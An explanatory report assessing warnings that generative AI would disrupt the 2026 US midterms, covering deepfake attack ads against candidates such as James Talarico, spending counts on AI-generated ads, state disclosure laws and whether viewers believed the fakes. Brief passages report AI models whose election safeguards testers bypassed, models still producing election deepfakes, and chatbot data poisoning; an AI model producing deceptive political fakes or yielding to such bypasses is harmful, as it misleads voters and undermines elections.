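# Warnings that AI would disrupt the 2026 US midterms, compared with what happened

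## What was predicted, and how a prediction can be judged

The United States held its midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term, so the presidency is not on the ballot. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and in most states a governor and state legislators. Control of Congress can depend on a few close contests, so a technology that influenced even a small share of voters could in principle affect which party wins it.

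For more than a year before the 2026 US midterms, researchers, officials and journalists warned that generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, would mislead or sway voters. After the vote, NPR and the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that AI did not seem to have swayed them. This may refute some of the warnings, but others were not about swaying voters, and a few were worded so loosely that no result could have counted against them.

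### Deepfakes, ads and chatbots

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, recording or image that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. "Cheap fakes" are genuine recordings that somebody has slowed down, cut or otherwise edited with ordinary tools. Deepfakes cost little to make. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that, according to the New Orleans magician who cloned President Joe Biden's voice for a fake phone message in January 2024, the job cost $1 and took 20 minutes. By 2026 party committees were making deepfake videos. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad that the National Republican Senatorial Committee published in March, which used AI-made footage of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, reading out real posts he had written years earlier on the social network X.

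An AI-generated ad is a political advertisement made or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI. Only some contain deepfakes. Cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like internet memes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*. The conservative group Citizens for Sanity showed a lifelike Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Many states require ads that might deceive to disclose their use of AI, and are more lenient toward obvious satire. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads by October, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

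Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text. A campaign can set up a chatbot to talk with voters on its behalf. Two days after the vote, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) described the risk that such a chatbot makes promises the campaign does not endorse. Voters can also put questions to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on the ballot, and two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source. The worry about persuasion comes from experiments in which conversations with a language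 model changed people's opinions, apparently because the program could supply facts and answer each person's objections.

### The precedent of 2024

People had expected AI to disrupt elections in 2024. The Fulcrum's *How Deepfakes and AI Misinformation Are Reshaping Election Risks* (2026) recalled talk of 2024 as the "first AI election". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation, amplified by AI, the most severe short-term global risk. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical 2025 review of the evidence, quotes one commentator who had foreseen a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

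A fake Biden call then reached thousands of voters in New Hampshire and told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. A Democratic consultant had commissioned it, and said he did it to raise the alarm about AI. Within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, described the "nightmare situation" to NPR in *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, which is available from Michigan Public. He said a bombshell image or recording released within a day of the vote would "set the world on fire", but none appeared.

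Several groups went back over the year to see what had happened instead. The study with the clearest design is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They took all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide and sorted them by whether the maker meant to deceive. In 39 cases there was no such intent. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to read out typed messages. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign, 19 seemed intended to improve the material. For the other 39 cases in the database, four of which were financial scams, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that doing the same thing without AI, such as by hiring a photo editor or voice actor, would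 never have cost more than a few hundred dollars.

The Knight First Amendment Institute piece concludes that political misinformation is a problem of demand. In its account, people seek out and share falsehoods that suit what they already believe, crude fakes are good enough for that, and additional fakes compete for the same attention. Its cost comparison is a little weaker than it seems, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for one item but not for each of ten thousand. The 78 cases are also suspiciously few for a year of elections around the world. The piece acknowledges in a note that many may be missing, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133.

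For PolitiFact, the American fact-checking site, Tuquero reviewed the site's own fact-checks and consulted seven university-based experts. Falsehoods about mail ballots, vote counting and voting machines had circulated widely, but they relied mostly on text posts and on images or video out of context. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. The foreign operations that American intelligence agencies flagged also used actors in staged videos more often than they used AI.

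The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted the AI fakes that went viral during three sets of elections in June and July 2024. It confirmed 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In January 2025 Stockwell told a parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024. There had been little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. But some users had become confused about whether election material was authentic.

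The agreement among these reviews is some evidence that they are right. But all of them start from cases that somebody noticed, so they could miss others, and none of them measured votes. Zeve Sanderson of New York University told NPR that researchers still lacked "a really good, rigorous sense" of how people had used generative AI at scale. Farid did not think AI had changed the outcome of the election, but did think it had affected people's thinking.

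### Why 2026 might differ

People most often justified the warnings by saying that the tools had improved. CivAI wrote in *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, a guide for election staff, that a year of progress had produced fakes "capable of fooling even well-informed voters". On its own, this is a weak reply to the 2024 reviews. If fakes failed for lack of demand, making them more lifelike would not create that demand, and the Knight First Amendment Institute piece had already rejected the idea that better technology would make the difference.

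Other reasons were stronger. Campaigns had held back in 2024, and a study that the Center for Democracy & Technology published in November 2025 found that they were wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and the public would react. By June 2026 that reluctance was fading, and Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force". Another reason was a year of cuts to the federal staff and programmes that detected foreign disinformation, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, described in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026).

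The role of chatbots had also changed since 2024. Late in that year's campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering election questions, so the election barely tested what happens when voters use a chatbot as a source. Midterms also consist of smaller contests. Stockwell had pointed out in the parliamentary evidence that voters may be more open-minded about candidates in local and regional races, and that fewer fact-checkers watch those races. This describes many House districts better than a presidential race, and it was perhaps the best argument against assuming that 2026 would go the way 2024 had.

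### The warnings

The main warnings fall under five routes by which AI might do harm. The dates are those of publication.

Deceptive ads, which viewers would take for real:

- December 2025: Linzer said that "we've only seen the tip of the iceberg" of AI's impact on elections, in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).
- 20 June 2026: Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) forecast the first election cycle in which deepfakes "play a significant role".
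- 22 June 2026: Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that voters would have "a harder and harder time telling truth from fiction".
- 19 October 2026: Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, made the claim in the headline.

Persuasive ads, which would work on viewers whether or not anyone was fooled:

- October 2025: the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders warned of an influence "greater than what many feared leading to 2024", in the wording of Berkman Klein Center's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025).
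- 28 April 2026: Joe Trippi, a Democratic strategist, said AI would "accelerate and amplify the most powerful negative attacks", in a *New York Times* essay that AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever* reported.
- 9 September 2026: Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure behaving badly in a fake "might still have negative emotions about them", even when they know it is synthetic.

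Chatbots that persuade or misinform:

- 17 November 2025: Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, warned of "data-poisoning attacks on chatbots", in which someone plants false material for the programs to absorb and repeat.
- 28 April 2026: Thomas Edsall, who wrote the *New York Times* essay, said that AI might "subvert the process of deliberation", and cited studies in which chatbots out-persuaded humans.
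- 2 November 2026: Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued that chatbots can lend influence operations "credibility that no social media post could match", in Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

False claims about voting, including those from influence operations (coordinated, concealed efforts, often by a foreign state, to shape opinion in another country):

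- February 2026: Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* held that AI "does not need to persuade a majority of the public to be effective", only to frighten or confuse enough people to alter what they do.
- 8 May 2026: Jessica Feldmark, a Maryland state legislator, ranked election misinformation "among the most serious threats" to democracy, in Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026).
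- 18 September 2026: Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, reported from tests of six popular AI models "how easily their election safeguards can be bypassed".
- 9 October 2026: Toluse Olorunnipa of *The Atlantic* called the results of such tests "ominous", in an article excerpted as Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).
- 15 October 2026: Senator Mark Warner said AI tools could help foreign actors "make their interference more effective", in Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*.
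- 23 October 2026: Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, wrote that "significant flaws remain in AI safeguards".
- 2 November 2026: Frances Haugen, the former Facebook engineer and whistleblower, told Xinhua that an information operation could now have "quality that was impossible in 2016" at very low cost.

General distrust, in which people stop believing what is true:

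- 17 April 2026: The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) quoted the view that without trusted evidence it is "very difficult to function as a civil society".
- 9 September 2026: Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that the main harm "is not that people will be duped". Persily worried more about the liar's dividend, the advantage that a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because everyone knows convincing fakes exist.
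- 9 September 2026: Sarah Kreps of Cornell said, in the same article, that constant vigilance is "tiring" and leads people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

None of these claims includes an estimate of how many votes would be affected or how likely the harm is. Most describe a capability, a weakness in the safeguards or a trend in campaigning, and the reader has to infer that it could lead to a stolen election.

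### The people who doubted it

*Don't Panic Yet*, published more than a year before the vote, made the fullest case against alarm. It breaks the fear of an AI flood of falsehoods into three premises: AI helps the makers of misinformation more than the makers of reliable information, the extra material reaches people and holds their attention, and it persuades them. The paper grants the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the other two. Against the second, it argues that attention is limited, that voters are already overwhelmed with messages during an election, and that most people get their news from a few sources they trust. Against the third, it cites decades of research on campaigns that found small effects or none.

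The argument is strong on deepfakes and mass advertising but weaker on chatbots. *Don't Panic Yet* accepts that conversations with language models change minds in experiments, but relies on the claim that few people outside a laboratory were having such conversations about politics. A 2024 survey of several countries had found 7 per cent using generative AI for political news and information. The one-in-five figure from the American consultants' survey is based on a different question asked in a single country, so the two figures do not establish a trend, but they suggest that this part of the case was quickly becoming outdated.

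CivAI and Kreps had narrower doubts. CivAI told election staff to expect AI to magnify existing threats more than create new ones, at least in this election. Kreps suspected that a deepfake ad could hurt the campaign that ran it, because people on both the left and the right distrust AI. An ad by Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, used a synthetic Talarico to deliver remarks based on real ones. Kreps thought Paxton would "be better served just letting the quotes speak for themselves".

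### Rules for judging

Adrian Shelley, Texas director of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Tuquero in June 2026 that it was already safe to say AI-generated content would play a bigger role than in 2024, but added, "What the actual impact will be remains to be seen." The first statement is a forecast of use, which anyone can check by counting ads. The second leaves open a forecast of effect, which has to be checked against what voters would have done otherwise. Researchers use the term "persuasion effect" for the change in vote choice or opinion that a message causes, compared with not seeing it, and measure it in percentage points or points on a rating scale. Persuasion is separate from mobilisation, which means getting existing supporters to vote, donate or volunteer, so an ad can raise a lot of money without persuading anyone. A large count of AI-generated ads therefore confirms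 forecasts of use but neither confirms nor refutes forecasts of changed votes.

Warnings that use the word "could" are harder to judge. "AI could disrupt the midterms" is compatible with both disruption and a quiet day, so neither outcome refutes it. Adding a probability only partly solves this. Suppose an alarmed forecaster gives some disaster a 10 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. If nothing happens, the forecaster had put 90 per cent on that outcome and the sceptic 99, so the quiet election favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A disaster would have favoured the forecaster by 10 to 1. One uneventful election can show whether the harm appeared, but it is very weak evidence about whether a warning of an unlikely event was reasonable. The practical course is to read each "could" as a claim that the harm would appear on a detectable scale, and to judge that claim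 separately from the judgement of whoever made it.

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. After the Biden call in 2024, regulators banned AI voices in robocalls, sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that these efforts had mattered. Kapoor and Narayanan would say the fakes would have had little effect anyway. Either account would explain a quiet year. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* says most of the state laws are too new for anyone to measure whether the penalties deter. It seems fair to credit a precaution only where there is some record of it stopping something. The existence of a law isn't such a record, but refused requests are, although Tuquero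 also reports that Meta's image tool easily produced pictures supporting the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. Safeguards that testers easily got past, as Norden and Harris did in 2026, are a poor explanation for the absence of harm.

With those rules in place, each warning can receive one of four verdicts:

- Borne out: the thing forecast happened, on roughly the scale the warning implied, and someone other than the person who gave the warning documented it.
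- Partly borne out: part of the forecast came true, for example the use of AI without the effect on voters, or the effect in a few places where the warning spoke of the whole country.
- Not borne out: someone looked where the harm would have shown up, with a method able to detect it, and did not find it.
- Cannot be told: nobody looked, or the available methods could not separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves an election. A harm that nobody reported belongs here unless somebody was in a position to notice it.

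## How many AI-generated ads ran, and who paid for them

Some of the warnings were about quantity. In September 2026 Axios described AI-generated ads as "flooding the airwaves and social media", and earlier that year PolitiFact reported that experts worried about "an inundated public". Counting ads is enough to check such forecasts, and the Wesleyan Media Project started counting in the spring.

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first total on 28 May, counting 33 ads on which sponsors had spent at least $19.7 million. Twenty of them had appeared since the beginning of April. By 4 September, the list had grown to 164 ads and just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Spending had reached at least $137 million by 11 October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).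 After the vote, Deck reported a final total of $187 million (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), crediting the figure to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact.

| Count | Ads found | Estimated spending | Republican side, share of ads | Democratic side, share of ads | Ads without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
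| 2024 cycle | – | under $50,000 | – | – | – |
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% | – | – |

Deck put the final total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending. That matches a 2024 baseline of just under $50,000, so the last row very probably continues the project's series.

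### What goes into the count

The project's staff find AI-generated ads in three ways. They search for ads with a disclaimer saying the makers used AI. They follow reports of AI ads from the news media and from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Their coders, who watch ads and record what is in them, also flag any that appear to use AI, which the team must then confirm. For each ad on the list, the project uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to run it.

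The $187 million is the cost of showing ads that contained some AI, and very little of it may have gone to AI itself. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the AI part of an ad can be anything from a handshake that replaces stock footage to the likeness of a candidate. The total includes the full cost of showing the ad with the handshake.

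The project calls its figures an undercount every time it publishes them, and it is surely right. No federal rule requires sponsors to disclose that they used AI, and a good synthetic crowd or background may look real. Michael Franz, one of the project's three directors, said that the team can catch obvious deepfakes but that "we miss less obvious uses of AI". The totals also leave out radio, where an AI voice is at least as easy to use, and cover only broadcast television, connected TV (streaming to a television set) and digital ads.

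The number of ads made with undetected AI help could be very large. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83 per cent of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. They use the tools to draft scripts, cut voiceovers, analyse data and write fundraising emails. If an ad counts as AI-generated because a chatbot drafted its script, a good share of the cycle's ads might qualify, and outsiders could not tell which.

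This matters less for testing the warnings, though, because the people who gave them were worried about invented scenes and cloned voices, not scripts, and the project is best at finding conspicuous fabrications. It could still miss a fabrication so convincing that no journalist, coder or opposing campaign noticed it. But opponents have a strong incentive to complain about fakes, so a heavily aired one would probably not have stayed hidden for long.

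### The comparison with 2024

An increase from under $50,000 to $187 million is more than 3,700-fold. AI advertising certainly grew a great deal, but that multiple is unreliable because the 2024 figure is so low. AdImpact's totals imply that political advertisers spent about $11.2 billion in the 2024 cycle. If the 2024 figure for AI-generated ads were complete, they would have accounted for less than one dollar in every 220,000.

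The 2024 count was probably incomplete. In May 2026 the project called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis" and said its coding had only just started, which suggests that nobody had gone through the 2024 ads with the same care. *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025) also used a different supplier, Vivvix CMAG, for its 2024 television data. And there were fewer disclaimers to search for in 2024, because only a little over a dozen states required them when Digiday covered the subject during that campaign, compared with 30 by October 2026.

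Digital ads were especially hard to check. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics searched Meta's and Google's public ad libraries for political ads that used AI. The center's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how they read through the ads one at a time, looking for a small grey line with the words "digitally created". They could not filter for this label because the companies had left it out of the data that researchers can export. The team's archive ultimately contained 71 examples of AI use of all kinds, many of which the national press had already covered.

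Even if the 2024 figure missed 99 per cent of the real spending, and the true amount was $5 million, the 2026 total would still be 37 times as large. Spending clearly rose, and Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen correctly forecast that AI content would play a bigger role than in 2024.

The growth within 2026 calls for the same caution, on a smaller scale. In May the project found AI ads mostly through disclaimers, news reports and watching for deepfakes. By September its coders were also flagging other AI visuals. Some of the increase from 33 ads to 164 must come from this broader search, but we can't tell how much.

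### Was it a flood?

A large sum can still be a small part of American political advertising. AdImpact's final total for the 2025–26 cycle was $12.06 billion, according to the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). The share that went to running AI-generated ads is therefore:

$187 million ÷ $12,060 million = 0.0155, or about 1.6 per cent

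That is roughly one dollar in 64. Total ad spending includes about $3 billion for down-ballot races, where the project may not have looked as closely. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives AdImpact's totals by office: nearly $3.4 billion for the Senate, $2.6 billion for governors and just over $2.4 billion for the House. Measured against those three offices alone, the AI share is 2.2 per cent.

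Before the vote, *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) put AI's share of all spending on midterm ads at "nearly a quarter", which can't be right. If $137 million had been a quarter of the total, all political ad spending by mid-October would have been about $550 million. *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) records a running total that passed $7 billion that month. For the final share to reach a quarter, the project must have missed about 15 of every 16 dollars spent on AI ads. Even if it missed half, the share would be only about 3 per cent.

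The share also seems to have stopped rising. In late May, AI-generated ads made up about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion that the project had recorded for congressional and governors' races. By 9 August, spending on those races had reached just under $3 billion (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Dividing the early September AI total by that amount gives 2.7 per cent, which is a little too high because the spending figure is four weeks older. The final share for the same offices was 2.2 per cent. These comparisons are rough, and the May share is probably too low because the project had done little coding by then. But they suggest that AI advertising grew in the autumn mainly because all advertising did.

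AI-generated ads could have made up a much larger share of advertising in some places than they did nationally. The October count included AI-generated ads in 34 states, but spending was very uneven. The Texas Senate race between James Talarico and Ken Paxton, which produced many of the best-known AI ads, drew $600 million in advertising, about a twentieth of the national total. If a quarter of all spending on AI-generated ads had gone to that race, they would have accounted for about 8 per cent of its advertising spending. A Texan who watched a lot of television would have seen many AI-generated ads, but far more conventional ones.

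Cheap production did not lead to a flood of paid ads because AI does not lower the price of airtime. Republicans told Axios in the spring that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). But by October, sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 on running each ad on the project's list. At that price, the airtime budget limits how many ads a campaign can show, however little each one costs to make.

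Nothing comparable limits videos that people post for free, which can reach a large audience without appearing in the project's spending totals. Fans of Spencer Pratt, the Los Angeles mayoral candidate, made many of the AI videos that promoted him, and Pratt then shared them on social media, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

By the rules set out earlier, the forecast of a flood of AI-generated ads was partly correct. Such ads were once rare but became a normal part of the campaign in most states, though they remained a very small part of paid advertising. A count of paid ads cannot show whether they flooded social media.

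### Why most of the sponsors were Republican

Republicans sponsored far more AI-generated ads than Democrats, and the difference in their overall advertising spending is too small to explain the gap. As of September, Republicans had sponsored 80 per cent of the AI-generated ads on the list, with 83 per cent of the spending. Democrats had sponsored 11 per cent, with 14 per cent of the spending, and independent candidates and issue groups paid for the rest. By October, the Republican share of spending on these ads had risen to 88 per cent. Across all advertising in the cycle, Republicans spent $5.51 billion and Democrats $5.11 billion. If both parties had used AI at the same rate, Republicans would have sponsored about 52 per cent of the two parties' AI-generated ads.

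Both campaigns and outside groups paid for AI ads. Citizens for Sanity, the group behind the ad of Talarico singing, posted six AI ads mocking him within several days. Outside groups paid for most of the advertising in that race during September, AI-generated or not, while Paxton's own campaign spent almost nothing, according to an October release from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026).

Part of the gap might come from the project's method, which is more likely to catch conspicuous fakes. Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). If Democratic ad-makers used AI mainly for backgrounds and voiceovers, the count would miss more of their work. However, more Republicans than Democrats also reported using AI daily in the consultants' survey, which does not depend on anyone spotting AI in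 an ad. So the gap is probably real, even if the count misstates its size.

Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that the difference between the parties reflects their voters' attitudes. He said campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they fear how their own supporters will react. President Trump and other Republican leaders have loudly supported building AI infrastructure, so Republican voters are more likely to be neutral or favourable toward an AI ad. This is plausible, but the gap between the parties' voters may not be very wide. In a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites, 63 per cent of Republicans opposed the construction of a data centre in their area, against 75 per cent of Democrats, though people who object to a nearby data centre may still like an AI ad.

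AI let Republican advertisers show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Tying a candidate to an unpopular figure is an old tactic, and AI removes the need for a real photograph of the two together. But this doesn't explain the gap between the parties, because Democrats could have done the same with unpopular Republicans. Low cost doesn't explain it either, since the tools cost both parties the same.

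The two sides judged the risk differently. Democrats were betting that voters' dislike of fabricated content would make it a liability, according to Tech Times UK. An October survey by the consultants' association's foundation gave them some evidence for this. In it, 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 per cent objected even to an AI version of the candidate's own voice. Democrats had also publicly opposed the practice, so they would look hypocritical if they made the same kind of ad. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that they wanted to require disclosure if they won back Congress, and Talarico said he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation.

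The gap between the parties was not fixed, though. PolitiFact found both Democrats and Republicans using AI in the Texas primaries, and Andrew Cuomo ran AI-made ads against Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race.

### What sponsors had to disclose

No federal law required a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads in 2026. The Federal Communications Commission's ban on AI voices in robocalls did not cover television or online ads. Ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) still described AI in politics as unregulated at the federal level.

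By October, 30 states required some kind of disclaimer, about twice as many as in 2024. Axios's statement in June that disclosure was voluntary was therefore true of federal law but not of most states. State laws differ in what they cover, and Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed this "patchwork" for the many ads that disclose nothing. In Texas, a disclosure bill passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so the $600 million contest between Talarico and Paxton took place without that requirement.

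Platforms can also set their own rules, as Meta and Google did with the "digitally created" label. But these rules apply only to ads shown on the platforms, and digital platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X had received only about 14 per cent of ad spending in House, Senate and governors' races through 9 August. Local broadcast television had received 46 per cent, connected TV 26 per cent and local cable 12 per cent.

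In September, 69 per cent of the ads on the project's list had no disclaimer, and those ads carried 78 per cent of the spending. Sponsors had therefore spent more on the average unlabelled ad, about $550,000, than on the average labelled one, about $345,000. This difference could reflect how the ads were found rather than big spenders hiding something. A search for disclaimers turns up small ads as easily as large ones, but an unlabelled ad is more likely to be noticed if many people see it.

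The same bias means that the true share of ads without disclaimers was probably higher than the project's figure. It may also explain part of the rise in the unlabelled share from 52 per cent in May to 69 per cent in September, because in May the coders had barely begun and their list leaned toward ads that identified themselves. The later rise, to 73 per cent in October, is harder to explain this way, because by subtraction only about nine of the 56 ads added after early September had a disclaimer.

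These percentages do not show how often sponsors broke the law. An ad without a disclaimer may have run in one of the 20 states that did not require one, or may have been exempt as satire. Measuring compliance would require matching each ad to the law of the state where it ran, which the project's September release does not do.

The warning that regulation would lag behind the technology proved correct for federal law, since spending on AI-generated ads reached nine figures without any national disclosure rule. It proved partly correct for the states. Their legislatures moved quickly by the usual standards, roughly doubling the number of disclosure laws in two years, but nearly three-quarters of the AI-generated ads that the project had found by October ran without a disclaimer.

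## Whether viewers took AI-made scenes for real

Nearly three-quarters of the AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October had no disclaimer, but an ad without one deceives a voter only if the voter believes what it shows. For a deepfake to convince somebody that a candidate did something they never did, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone makes a fake that looks like real footage. This was the easy part by 2026, though small mistakes still gave some ads away.
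2. A voter sees it. Many never do, because most political ads run in one state or district and people skip or ignore a lot of them.
3. The voter gets no disclaimer, or misses it. A clear notice that stays on screen from the start can stop the deception here. A late or vague one may not.
4. The voter believes that the event happened. An absurd scene can fail at this point however good the picture is, and so can a believable one if the voter distrusts attack ads.
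5. No correction reaches the voter. A fact-check, a news report or a reply from the candidate can undo the belief, but only for people who come across it and trust it.

A fake with a large audience can deceive far fewer voters than it reaches, because some viewers notice the disclaimer, some doubt the scene, and some later hear a correction. As an invented example, suppose a million voters see a fake, 80 per cent of them miss the disclaimer, a quarter of those believe the scene, and three-quarters of the believers never hear a correction. That would leave 150,000 people deceived. The real percentages for the 2026 ads are unknown.

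Viewers can also believe what a scene implies without believing the scene itself. A viewer may realise that James Talarico never put on a dress and sang about transgender children, and still conclude from the ad that he supports surgery for minors. The ad has then misled the viewer even though the viewer knew the scene was fake, and a cartoon could have left the same impression.

### The ads about James Talarico

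On 11 March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out his own old posts from X. Tuquero does not mention a disclaimer or say how many people watched it. Anyone who took the video for real was wrong to think Talarico had recorded it, although he did write the words. The committee invented the delivery, which can matter because a synthetic face can look smug or gleeful about a line that somebody typed years earlier.

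The six ads that Citizens for Sanity had posted by 22 June invented more. Besides the singing Talarico, they showed a dishevelled street preacher with Talarico's face and a sign reading "God is nonbinary". In another ad, Talarico swept the ground in front of a border fence and rolled out a mat with the words "Everybody is welcome", while tattooed men with guns cheered. The real Talarico had said the border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". PolitiFact had already corrected the shortened quote in May, after Talarico's opponent Ken Paxton left out the lock. The song's line about "changing the gender of all your offspring" had less basis, since Talarico said in an interview on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

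Tuquero does not say whether these ads had disclaimers either, but reports that they had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook (an impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen) and that people had viewed the singing ad millions of times online. One person can account for several impressions, and many of the viewers may have lived outside Texas. Talarico and Paxton together had about 9.6 million votes in the count that ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed the next morning, or about seven votes for every Facebook impression.

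Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the ban did not cover ads in March or June. Zelly Martin, the communication researcher, told Tuquero that by the time the ban applied, "a lot of the damage" would already have happened.

In September, Paxton's campaign released its own deepfake. As Dale Leal describes it, Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. The voice and face seem real, but Talarico starts with a pen and ends with crayons, drawing his own crowned face on an open Bible. After 20 seconds, a notice appears at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." Viewers who skip the ad or look away before then miss it. Those who see it learn that the pictures are synthetic, but not whether the words are. The ad drew on real remarks and,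 according to Axios, altered some of the wording, so a viewer could correctly decide that the scene was fake and still wrongly accept the altered lines as exact quotations.

Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) described an August ad that showed Talarico as a doctor preparing to operate on a young child. Viewers could reject the scene just by knowing that Talarico is a politician and not a surgeon, but to reject its message they had to know his position on surgery for minors, which is much less widely known. Talarico's campaign seems to have worried mainly about the message. In one of the reply ads described in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026), he told viewers that he did not support such surgery.

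### Abdul El-Sayed and Jon Ossoff

The ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, had a much clearer disclaimer. According to Solender, it disclosed both in writing and aloud that it was created "in whole or in part" with AI. Front Line Action, a political action committee aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz, sponsored the ad. It showed El-Sayed, who is Muslim, in a family photo with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in face veils. It also showed him playing a board game with Piker and El-Sayed's half-sister, using cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The photo, the game and the cards are fake, but the people are real.

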